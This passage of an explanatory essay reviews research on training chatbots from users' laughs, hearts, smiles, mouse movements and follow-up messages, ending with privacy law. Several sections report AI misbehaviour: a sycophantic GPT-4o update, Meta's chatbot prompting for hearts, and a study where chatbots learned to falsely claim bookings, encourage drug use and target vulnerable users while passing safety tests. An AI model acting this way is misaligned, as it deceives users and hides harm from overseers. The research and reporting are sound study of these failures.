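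The replies picked to get long answers were the most popular but also among the most unfriendly. Pang and colleagues had foreseen that length might mislead, since a long answer can be a tirade. Picking replies by predicted joy had drawbacks too. Of the replies picked this way, 49% asked for information, compared with 32.5% of ordinary replies, and some of the extra questions were off topic. The researchers also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

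These results are more encouraging than those of Jaques and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the method. A program that picks from 20 replies the chatbot might have written anyway can make any given reply at most 20 times as likely as before, which limits how far the chatbot can drift. Joy may also be a better cue than laughter, since a program that checks the whole message for joy uses more information than one that searches for "ha".

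### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a similar method on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a reward model picked one. The researchers tried three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second predicted whether the user would press a button to get a different reply, and the third predicted both.

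Each new user chatted with one version for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model. Retention is the share of users who were still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

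A developer who looked only at conversation length would have chosen the first version, which kept the fewest users of the three. The second version barely lengthened conversations but kept twice as many extra users as the first. A request for another reply is close to an explicit complaint, since a person who presses that button wants something else, whereas people continue a conversation for many reasons.

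Star ratings also hinted that avoiding bad replies matters more than pursuing excellent ones. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time. When the reward model predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars, conversations got 9 or 10% longer. When it predicted whether a reply would get four stars, they got about 1% longer, within the margin of error. However, the researchers measured only conversation length in this test.

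Conversation length also depends on things other than content. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Retention is also an imperfect measure of approval, because people may return to an app out of habit or loneliness.

### A robot that learned from laughs and smiles

A text chatbot can count only typed laughter. A year before the "ha" experiment, *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) used smiles and audible laughter to train a robot called Reeti, which told jokes, pulled faces and made silly noises. Software used a webcam and a microphone to estimate how likely the listener was to be smiling and how likely they were to be laughing. The robot's reward was the average of the two estimates from the punchline to the end of the joke. The robot tried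 every kind of act once, then mostly chose the kind with the highest expected reward.

Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 acts, one by the learning robot and one by a version that chose its acts at random. Overall, the two versions drew about the same amount of laughing and smiling.

The learning robot did better in the first session alone, when 12 students watched each version (p = 0.02). But the 12 students who had started with the learning robot also reacted more in the second session, when their robot chose at random. Weber and colleagues attribute this to a good first impression. Alternatively, that group may have happened to include more people who laugh readily. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but someone with an excellent sense of humour may seldom laugh aloud.

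When the researchers asked students which version they preferred, 54% chose the one they had seen last and 25% chose the one they had seen first. Some students' answers suggested that the random robot was funnier, and Weber and colleagues think this was because it was more varied. A robot that repeats whatever got the most laughs soon becomes predictable, which makes it less funny. Some students also got a joke so late that they laughed only after the next act had begun, so the robot could attribute their laughter to the wrong act.

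### Pleasing, flattering, provoking and prompting

A system can increase a reaction in several ways, and only some of them involve a better answer. Suppose Rosa asks a chatbot whether she can stop paying rent on her new flat until her old landlord returns her deposit. It could please her by explaining why that is a bad idea and how to get the deposit back. It could flatter her by telling her she is right and very brave. It could provoke her by saying that tenants who lose deposits usually deserve to, or prompt her to reply by asking what colour the old kitchen was. She might send a heart after either of the first two messages and would probably reply to either of the last two. A training process that counts hearts or replies doesn't distinguish between these ways of getting them.

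When Meta trained its AI chatbot on heart reactions, it found a clear case of the chatbot prompting users for them. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicted hearts, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users. When the weights were 0.1 for hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, users sent 9.7% more hearts. When hearts had a weight of 0.3, users sent 28% more, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell further than it had at 0.1. Its safety score fell about equally at both weights.

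When training emphasized hearts too much, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use hearts to say goodbye, so a chatbot can get them by saying goodbye first.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* uses a model in which users react only if they like an answer and also bother to respond. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's messages and send a heart for one in 600 of those, so that 0.1% of all messages get hearts. If fonder goodbyes lead users to send a heart for about one in 470 of the messages they like, hearts increase by 28% even though users like no more messages than before. In the real case, users may have sent some or all of the extra hearts because they liked more messages, since the chatbot's tone also became more positive and bubbly, and some users may have enjoyed that.

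Han and colleagues had checked hearts as a cue before using them. New users who gave a larger share of hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so training hadn't given them an incentive to elicit hearts. The 2020 comparison of laughter with votes had the same limitation, since those systems hadn't yet been trained to elicit laughter.

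### When the feedback is explicit

Explicit feedback also caused trouble for OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

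The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the experts' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

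OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A thumbs-up is a much more direct sign of approval than a laugh, and the users in the test may well have approved of what they read. But people can approve of an answer that is bad for them, and better evidence of approval wouldn't solve this problem. Rosa might give a thumbs-up to the message that called her brave, then regret it when the eviction notice arrived. Nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

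Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied such training under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small chatbot that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback.

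In one setting, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

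Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a mixture in which only 2% of users did. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, but behaved properly with almost everyone else. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of harm, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the original.

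The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, though in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

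Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they wrote the rules for the simulated users' feedback. Their experiments therefore show what a chatbot can learn from flawed feedback, but not how often it would learn the same things from real users. The training method probably matters less than the feedback, since a preliminary test with a different method gave similar results.

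### Holding back

Users' reactions played a smaller part in more recent work at Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, which gave them a strong reason to use the reactions of millions of users. They trained programs to predict hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. But the data remained noisy even after heavy filtering, and they relied mainly on trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. They used only two of the predicted reactions, thumbs-up and a further message, to help select training examples.

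Annotators' choices can also fail as a training target. One reward model, trained on annotated conversations with the public, rated Version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. But in a week-long test with real users, one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard on a reward model that was no longer reliable for the chatbot's replies. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, so they could have noticed the problem from the disagreement between the two models. They now treat such a gap as a warning sign and try to keep the score around 60%, and never above 65%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again.

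Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was one of the most successful, with an 18.2% rise in the same engagement measure that later fell. Emojis may therefore have been harmless or even welcome up to a point, but the researchers changed too much between versions to be sure. They also found that their chatbots overused "OMG" and "LOL", and wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data.

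Other developers train on what users say in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses these messages directly, together with each user's history, instead of proxies such as the length of a reply. However, when Liu and colleagues trained a model on follow-up comments, it improved on short questions written for a test but not on longer, more complex ones.

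## How can a reaction be turned into usable evidence?

The most direct way to measure the likelihood ratio for laughter is to have users rate a random sample of replies, whether or not they laughed. This takes many ratings because laughs are rare. In an invented example, users rate 2,000 replies. They laugh at 72 of the 1,200 they approve of (6%) and 32 of the other 800 (4%). The likelihood ratio is 1.5, but the usual margin of error runs from about 1 to 2.25. Even with 2,000 ratings, the developer can barely rule out that laughter is unrelated to approval.

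Because ratings are scarce, researchers have tried to learn more from each one, and to learn from comments in which users explain what they want.

### Dividing one rating among many remarks

People can rate a conversation after it ends, but a single rating doesn't show which remarks made it good. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, using the CANDOR video calls, which average 159 turns. Their method, GELI, divides a participant's rating among the remarks, guided by the listener's facial expressions.

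The rating was each person's answer, on a scale up to 100, to how positive or negative they had felt during the call. A small language model reads each remark, together with the conversation before it, and gives the remark a score. Training adjusts the scores so that they add up to the rating:

rating error = (rating − sum of the scores)²

Many different sets of scores for individual remarks can fit the same conversation rating. If a conversation of three remarks is rated 60, the scores could be 20, 20 and 20, or 50, 10 and 0. Comparing many conversations narrows the possibilities, since remarks typical of highly rated conversations should get higher scores. In practice, though, a model trained only on ratings gave most remarks similar scores.

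GELI therefore adds a second source of information. A program reads the listener's face in two-second stretches of video and marks the reaction 1 if the expression looks positive and 0 if it doesn't. Training also pulls each remark's score towards its mark:

expression error = (mark − score)²

The two targets are on a similar scale, because a rating of 80 spread over 159 turns comes to about 0.5 per turn. Training minimises a weighted mixture of the two errors. The finished reward model takes only the words as input, so it can score a text chatbot's replies without any facial data. Lee and colleagues used it to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

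Crowdworkers then read parts of conversations, each with several possible next replies, and ticked every reply that fitted a description. The table shows the percentage of replies they ticked.

| Source of the reply | Would make the user feel positive | Would talk to this chatbot again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on ratings alone | 16% | 11% | 69% |
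| Trained on facial expressions alone | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained on both (GELI) | 44% | 42% | 81% |
| What the person in the call really said | 16% | 17% | 85% |

Facial expressions alone didn't improve the chatbot on the first two questions, and ratings alone made it worse, but combining the two improved it a good deal. This is the best result so far for a reward based partly on smiles, and it fits the earlier experiments with laughter, in which a reaction alone was a poor target.

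However, the last row suggests that the crowdworkers' ratings didn't reflect how the people in the calls felt. The crowdworkers gave the real replies some of their lowest ratings, although only about 2% of the participants' ratings were below 50. A reply such as "uh huh" can be welcome during a call but seem worthless to someone reading it.

The crowdworkers also disagreed about individual replies. When Lee and colleagues had a second person judge 100 samples, the two agreed on 60% of the judgements about positive feelings. In the main results, crowdworkers ticked roughly a quarter of the replies overall, and two people who each ticked a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time. Crowdworkers may still prefer one chatbot to another on average, but their judgements of single replies seem close to random. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences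 between versions could be due to chance.

The reward model predicted how people felt only slightly better than guessing the average every time. Its scores typically missed the rating of a new conversation by 13.3 points, compared with 15.7 for the average. Facial expressions were also a weak guide. Annotators who read only the text expected 61% of the remarks that drew a positive expression to please the listener, compared with 52% of the other remarks. Strangers on a video call often smile out of courtesy, and the program classified 40% of the expressions as happy.

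GELI gives low scores to repetition and backchannels, and Lee and colleagues consider this a strength. That may suit a text chatbot, but a voice assistant trained this way might learn not to say "mm-hm" while a user tells it a story, and people tell stories less well when the listener responds less.

### Asking a language model to divide the rating

GELI's designers had to decide in advance to count a positive expression as 1 and everything else as 0. In a later version, described in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition* (2025), Lee, Park and colleagues left this interpretation to o3-mini, an OpenAI language model.

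Software measures the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and other facial expressions. It averages each measurement over a remark and describes the result in words. A language model receives the transcript with these descriptions and the listener's final rating. It is prompted to give each of the other person's remarks a positive, negative or zero score so that the scores add up to the rating. A smaller model then learns to predict the scores from the words alone and serves as the reward model.

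In one call, a speaker asks, "So um are you done with school? have you finished college?" The version given only the transcript scored this as neutral or slightly good, presumably because a question shows interest. The version also given descriptions of the listener's behaviour scored it as clearly negative. The researchers suggest that the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable, though nobody asked the listener to confirm this. Their explanation is plausible because a question about college can embarrass someone who dropped out.

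The descriptions made little difference to crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers said they would talk again to the original Llama 2 in 16% of cases, to the version trained from transcripts alone in 20%, to the one that also used descriptions in 21%, and to GELI in 23%. The transcript version did slightly better than the one with descriptions on positive feelings (25% and 23%). Most of the improvement could therefore come from what the language model had learned about pleasant conversation, with the listener's reactions adding little.

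The 2025 paper also reports that the scores add up to within about 5 points of the real rating, compared with 13 for GELI. If this figure describes o3-mini's own scores, a close match would be automatic, because the prompt includes the total. The paper's formula suggests that the figure describes the smaller model, which would be a much stronger result. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of the prompt can change the scores considerably.

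Commercial developers can't copy either experiment directly, because the CANDOR terms of use allow only academic or scientific research. A company would need to record and survey its own volunteers.

### Learning which behaviour goes with a choice

Another approach is to record behaviour and explicit choices together and let a program find the connection, so the designers don't have to decide what any movement means. In the study of mouse movements and gaze, Chang and colleagues measured how far people read into each answer, how long they spent on it, and where they were looking at each stage. People tended to read further into the answer they preferred.

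| What the program used | Correct guesses about which answer the person preferred |
|---|---|
| The text alone | 55% |
| All the measurements | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measurements, without the mouse | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measurements, without gaze | 63% |
| The 50 most useful measurements | 64% |

The 61% for all the measurements is the fairer estimate, because choosing the top 50 on the test data may have inflated the 64%. If the program is equally accurate for both answers, 61% corresponds to a modest likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But everyone who uses a computer with a mouse leaves such traces, without stopping to fill in a form.

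The researchers used the program's guesses to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored answers out of 10 before and after training. Training on guesses based on mouse data and text measurements raised the score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for guesses by a model that read only the text. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcams track eyes imprecisely. Training on the workers' choices raised the score by only 0.11. However, the program's guesses came with confidence levels, which the training method used to emphasise the clearest cases. The workers' choices had no confidence levels, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse data is more accurate evidence of what people prefer than their stated choices.

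How mouse movements relate to preference depends on how the answers are displayed. Mouse movements were most useful for long answers, since people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. Workers also read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. A developer who moved the answers or switched to a phone app would have to collect new choices and train the program again. The program can't score an answer until somebody has read it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score thousands of unread answers during training.

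The same method could work for laughter. A developer would record each laugh with its timing, the person's usual rate of laughing and what they said next, then train a program to predict private ratings. The developer would have to test the program on people whose data was not used in training, since it could otherwise do well by learning the habits of a few frequent users.

### Using what people say next

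A follow-up message can be much more informative than a movement or a laugh. Liu and colleagues sorted such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: repeating or rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. Late in long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback of some kind.

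Finding feedback automatically is difficult. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check every message in 108 hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback.

They then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to questions that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the old answer and the complaint. The researchers trained Vicuna, an older chatbot, on each set. The two tests use different scales, but a higher score is better on both.

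| What Vicuna learned from | Short questions written for a test | Harder questions from real users |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

One explanation the researchers offer for the drop on the harder questions is that these questions already spell out what the user wants. A chatbot that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the written instructions less closely.

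Praise was risky to use as evidence because some users praised the chatbot for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward those answers too.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints look less useful than they are because AI judges overlook the improvements that complaints lead to. In their test on real conversations, users' comments doubled the share of problems that a small model fixed. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, fixed 70% of the problems without the comments and 89% with them.

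The researchers then looked only at cases where, according to an AI judge, the revision made with the comment fixed the problem and the one made without it did not. A second AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, and could call a tie. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Revisions made without the comment more often improved tone or layout, which seems to have influenced the judge's choices.

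This is a reasonable reply to Liu and colleagues, who also relied on automatic judges, but the evidence from real conversations is shaky. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the first judge, so when the two judges disagreed, either could have been wrong.

A more controlled experiment gives firmer support. The researchers put one fault in each of a set of good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Knowing the fault let them check the repair more reliably, and here human checkers agreed closely with the automatic verdicts. However, the second judge chose the corrected answer in only 55% of the larger model's cases.

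Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded praise from their study, along with comments that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Their results therefore support learning from complaints about faults that would bother anyone, but don't show whether positive reactions are useful.

### Why a correction is worth more than a laugh

In the experiment with planted faults, the researchers also varied how much the comment revealed. The table shows how often each model repaired the answer.

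| What the comment revealed | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 49% | 86% |
| The answer is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong with it | 66% | 93% |
| How to put it right | 81% | 96% |

Telling the smaller model how to correct the fault helped about three times as much as telling it only that there was one. Most reactions would rank below even the vaguest comment in the table, because a laugh rarely gives a verdict as clear as "That's wrong."

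*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use the detail in a correction without first turning it into a score. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

The model first calculates how likely it was to write each word of its answer when it had seen only the question. It then repeats the calculation with the objection added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. Each word gets a score:

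score = log (probability with the objection ÷ probability without it)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 80% to 88% and lowers the probability of continuing with a comma from 60% to 3%. "YES" then scores about +0.1 and the comma about −3. The model learns to keep the answer and drop the rest, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole sentence.

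The instruction to use the message as a guide is essential. A long-winded answer makes the objection more likely, so a model that only inferred which answer probably came before the objection would favour the long-winded one. The method works only if the model treats the objection as a request to do something different.

The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on all five reported tests. On one test, it followed all the instructions in 85.0% of prompts, up from 83.9%. When it was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, most of the gains were smaller, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. A smaller model scored lower on those questions after training, even with the selected conversations.

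A follow-up unrelated to the answer should teach the model nothing, and it usually teaches very little. When a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 times 4, the scores were close to zero. Sometimes, though, the model treated a change of topic as mild praise. This could reward a bad answer, because people also change the subject when they have given up on it.

The method depends on the model interpreting each message correctly, which is easy for "I said YES or NO only" and hard for "haha". A user who typed "haha" after "YES, water is wet" might be amused by the solemn answer or by the chatbot's failure to follow the instruction. The model could only guess, and training would then reinforce that guess.

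A clear message can also teach a model the wrong thing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to mislead the model. A user who thanks the chatbot for a dangerous answer would make it more likely to give others. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with praise.

### Cues that disappear before anyone can use them

Developers who want to study spoken reactions often search transcripts, which may omit them. *The timing bottleneck* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) tested five speech recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper and systems from Amazon and Google, on an hour of natural conversation in each of six languages. In the human transcripts, about half of all turns began slightly before the previous one had ended. None of the recognisers could show two people talking at once. Transcripts that leave out overlapping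 speech can miss up to 15% of all speech.

Short responses such as "mmhm" and "oh" were among the words that speech recognisers missed most often, because people tend to say them while someone else is talking. In one English excerpt, one recogniser left out a listener's "yeah" and another added it to the other person's turn. A program that labelled what each person was doing found too few backchannels and agreements in the automatic transcripts, and usually too many questions.

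Such losses can bias a comparison between two voice assistants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gets 100 "mm-hm"s in a day. The first pauses often, so 80 of them come in silence and 20 while it is talking. The second rarely pauses, so 20 come in silence and 80 while it is talking. A recogniser that catches 90% of those in silence and 30% of those during speech will find 78 for the first assistant and 42 for the second. The developer would wrongly conclude that users respond less to the second.

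Recognisers have changed since 2023, so these results don't show how well current ones perform. A developer can check by having someone transcribe an hour of recordings by hand, including every laugh and "mm-hm", and comparing that with the automatic transcript. Speech models that process sound directly can do without a transcript during a conversation, but the problem returns if the developer later studies the conversations as text.

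A reward model that takes audio as input could use what a transcript leaves out. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for spoken conversation in *SDiaReward*. They trained it on about 13,000 pairs of recordings, with one in each pair designed to be better, rather than on listeners' reactions. In most pairs, the better one was a recording of people talking and the worse one was a synthetic version of the same conversation. In the rest, both were synthetic, and the better one had a more casual script with fillers and unfinished phrases.

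The larger version of the model chose the human recording over the synthetic one 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Google's general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is impressive as a test of natural sound, but natural-sounding speech can still contain terrible advice. A voice assistant trained on this reward might learn to say "um" and sound more human without users approving any more of what it says.

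*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* comes closer to real use. It uses conversations between people and Moshi, a voice chatbot that can listen while it talks, to create more than 150,000 pairs of worse and better replies. Training on these pairs made Moshi's replies more factual and safer. However, an AI judge, rather than the users, picked out the bad replies and suggested better ones, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's laughter or hesitation was useful.

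### Permission to watch and listen

The workers in the mouse and gaze study agreed to the recording, and the researchers didn't keep any video. Chang and colleagues worry that their results could encourage companies to track people who haven't agreed. Someone who shares a conversation with a chatbot may not expect the company to study where they looked or how their voice changed. Rosa may have accepted the terms for her smart speaker, but in a shared kitchen its microphone also records people who haven't, such as Ben, who only laughed at her expression.

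The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts some of these methods. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and its introductory text lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions. A program that detects an expression, such as a smile, isn't covered unless it uses the expression to infer an emotion, such as amusement. The definition also excludes programs that analyse only typed words, so the Act treats a recorded laugh and a typed "haha" differently, even if a developer draws the same conclusion from both.

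Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may not infer employees' satisfaction with an office assistant from their voices, or a school pupils' satisfaction with an AI tutor from their faces. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition in most other settings have had to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. These were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Whether they apply in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal.

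### Reviewing conversations instead of rewarding laughs

A cue too weak to serve as a reward can still help a developer decide which conversations to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of a voice assistant's 10,000 conversations contain a serious mistake. Users give a short laugh right after a reply in 20% of those conversations and in 4% of the others. A developer who reads only the conversations with such a laugh will read 100 with a mistake and 380 without one.

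Reviewers who read all 480 conversations with a laugh will find a serious mistake in 21% of them, about four times the 5% rate in a random selection. If the developer instead subtracted a point of reward for every laugh, 79% of the penalties would fall on conversations without a serious mistake, and the assistant might learn to stop making jokes.

When a laugh is used only to flag a conversation for review, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, whereas a false reward would change how the assistant behaves with everyone. The reviewer can also read what came before and after the laugh, as a conversation analyst would, and notice, for example, that the user was laughing at a flatmate. As long as the developer doesn't train the assistant on the flags, the assistant has no incentive to produce or prevent laughs, so the cue should stay about as informative as it was at the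 start.

But in this example, flags miss 400 of the 500 conversations with a mistake, because users don't laugh in them. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations might conclude that the assistant's mistakes are mostly funny. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, so they can estimate how often users laugh when there is a mistake and when there isn't, and notice if the likelihood ratio changes after an update.

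The protection also weakens if the developer uses the reviewers' findings for training. An assistant that learns only from mistakes people laughed at may keep making the ones nobody notices. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots sometimes learned subtler manipulation after a filter removed the obvious cases from their training data.

Review also intrudes on users' privacy, because somebody reads their conversations. A developer could reduce this intrusion by asking users a short question, such as "What will you do now?", after a few randomly chosen replies. Asking only after laughs would leave out everyone who was satisfied or disappointed but didn't laugh.
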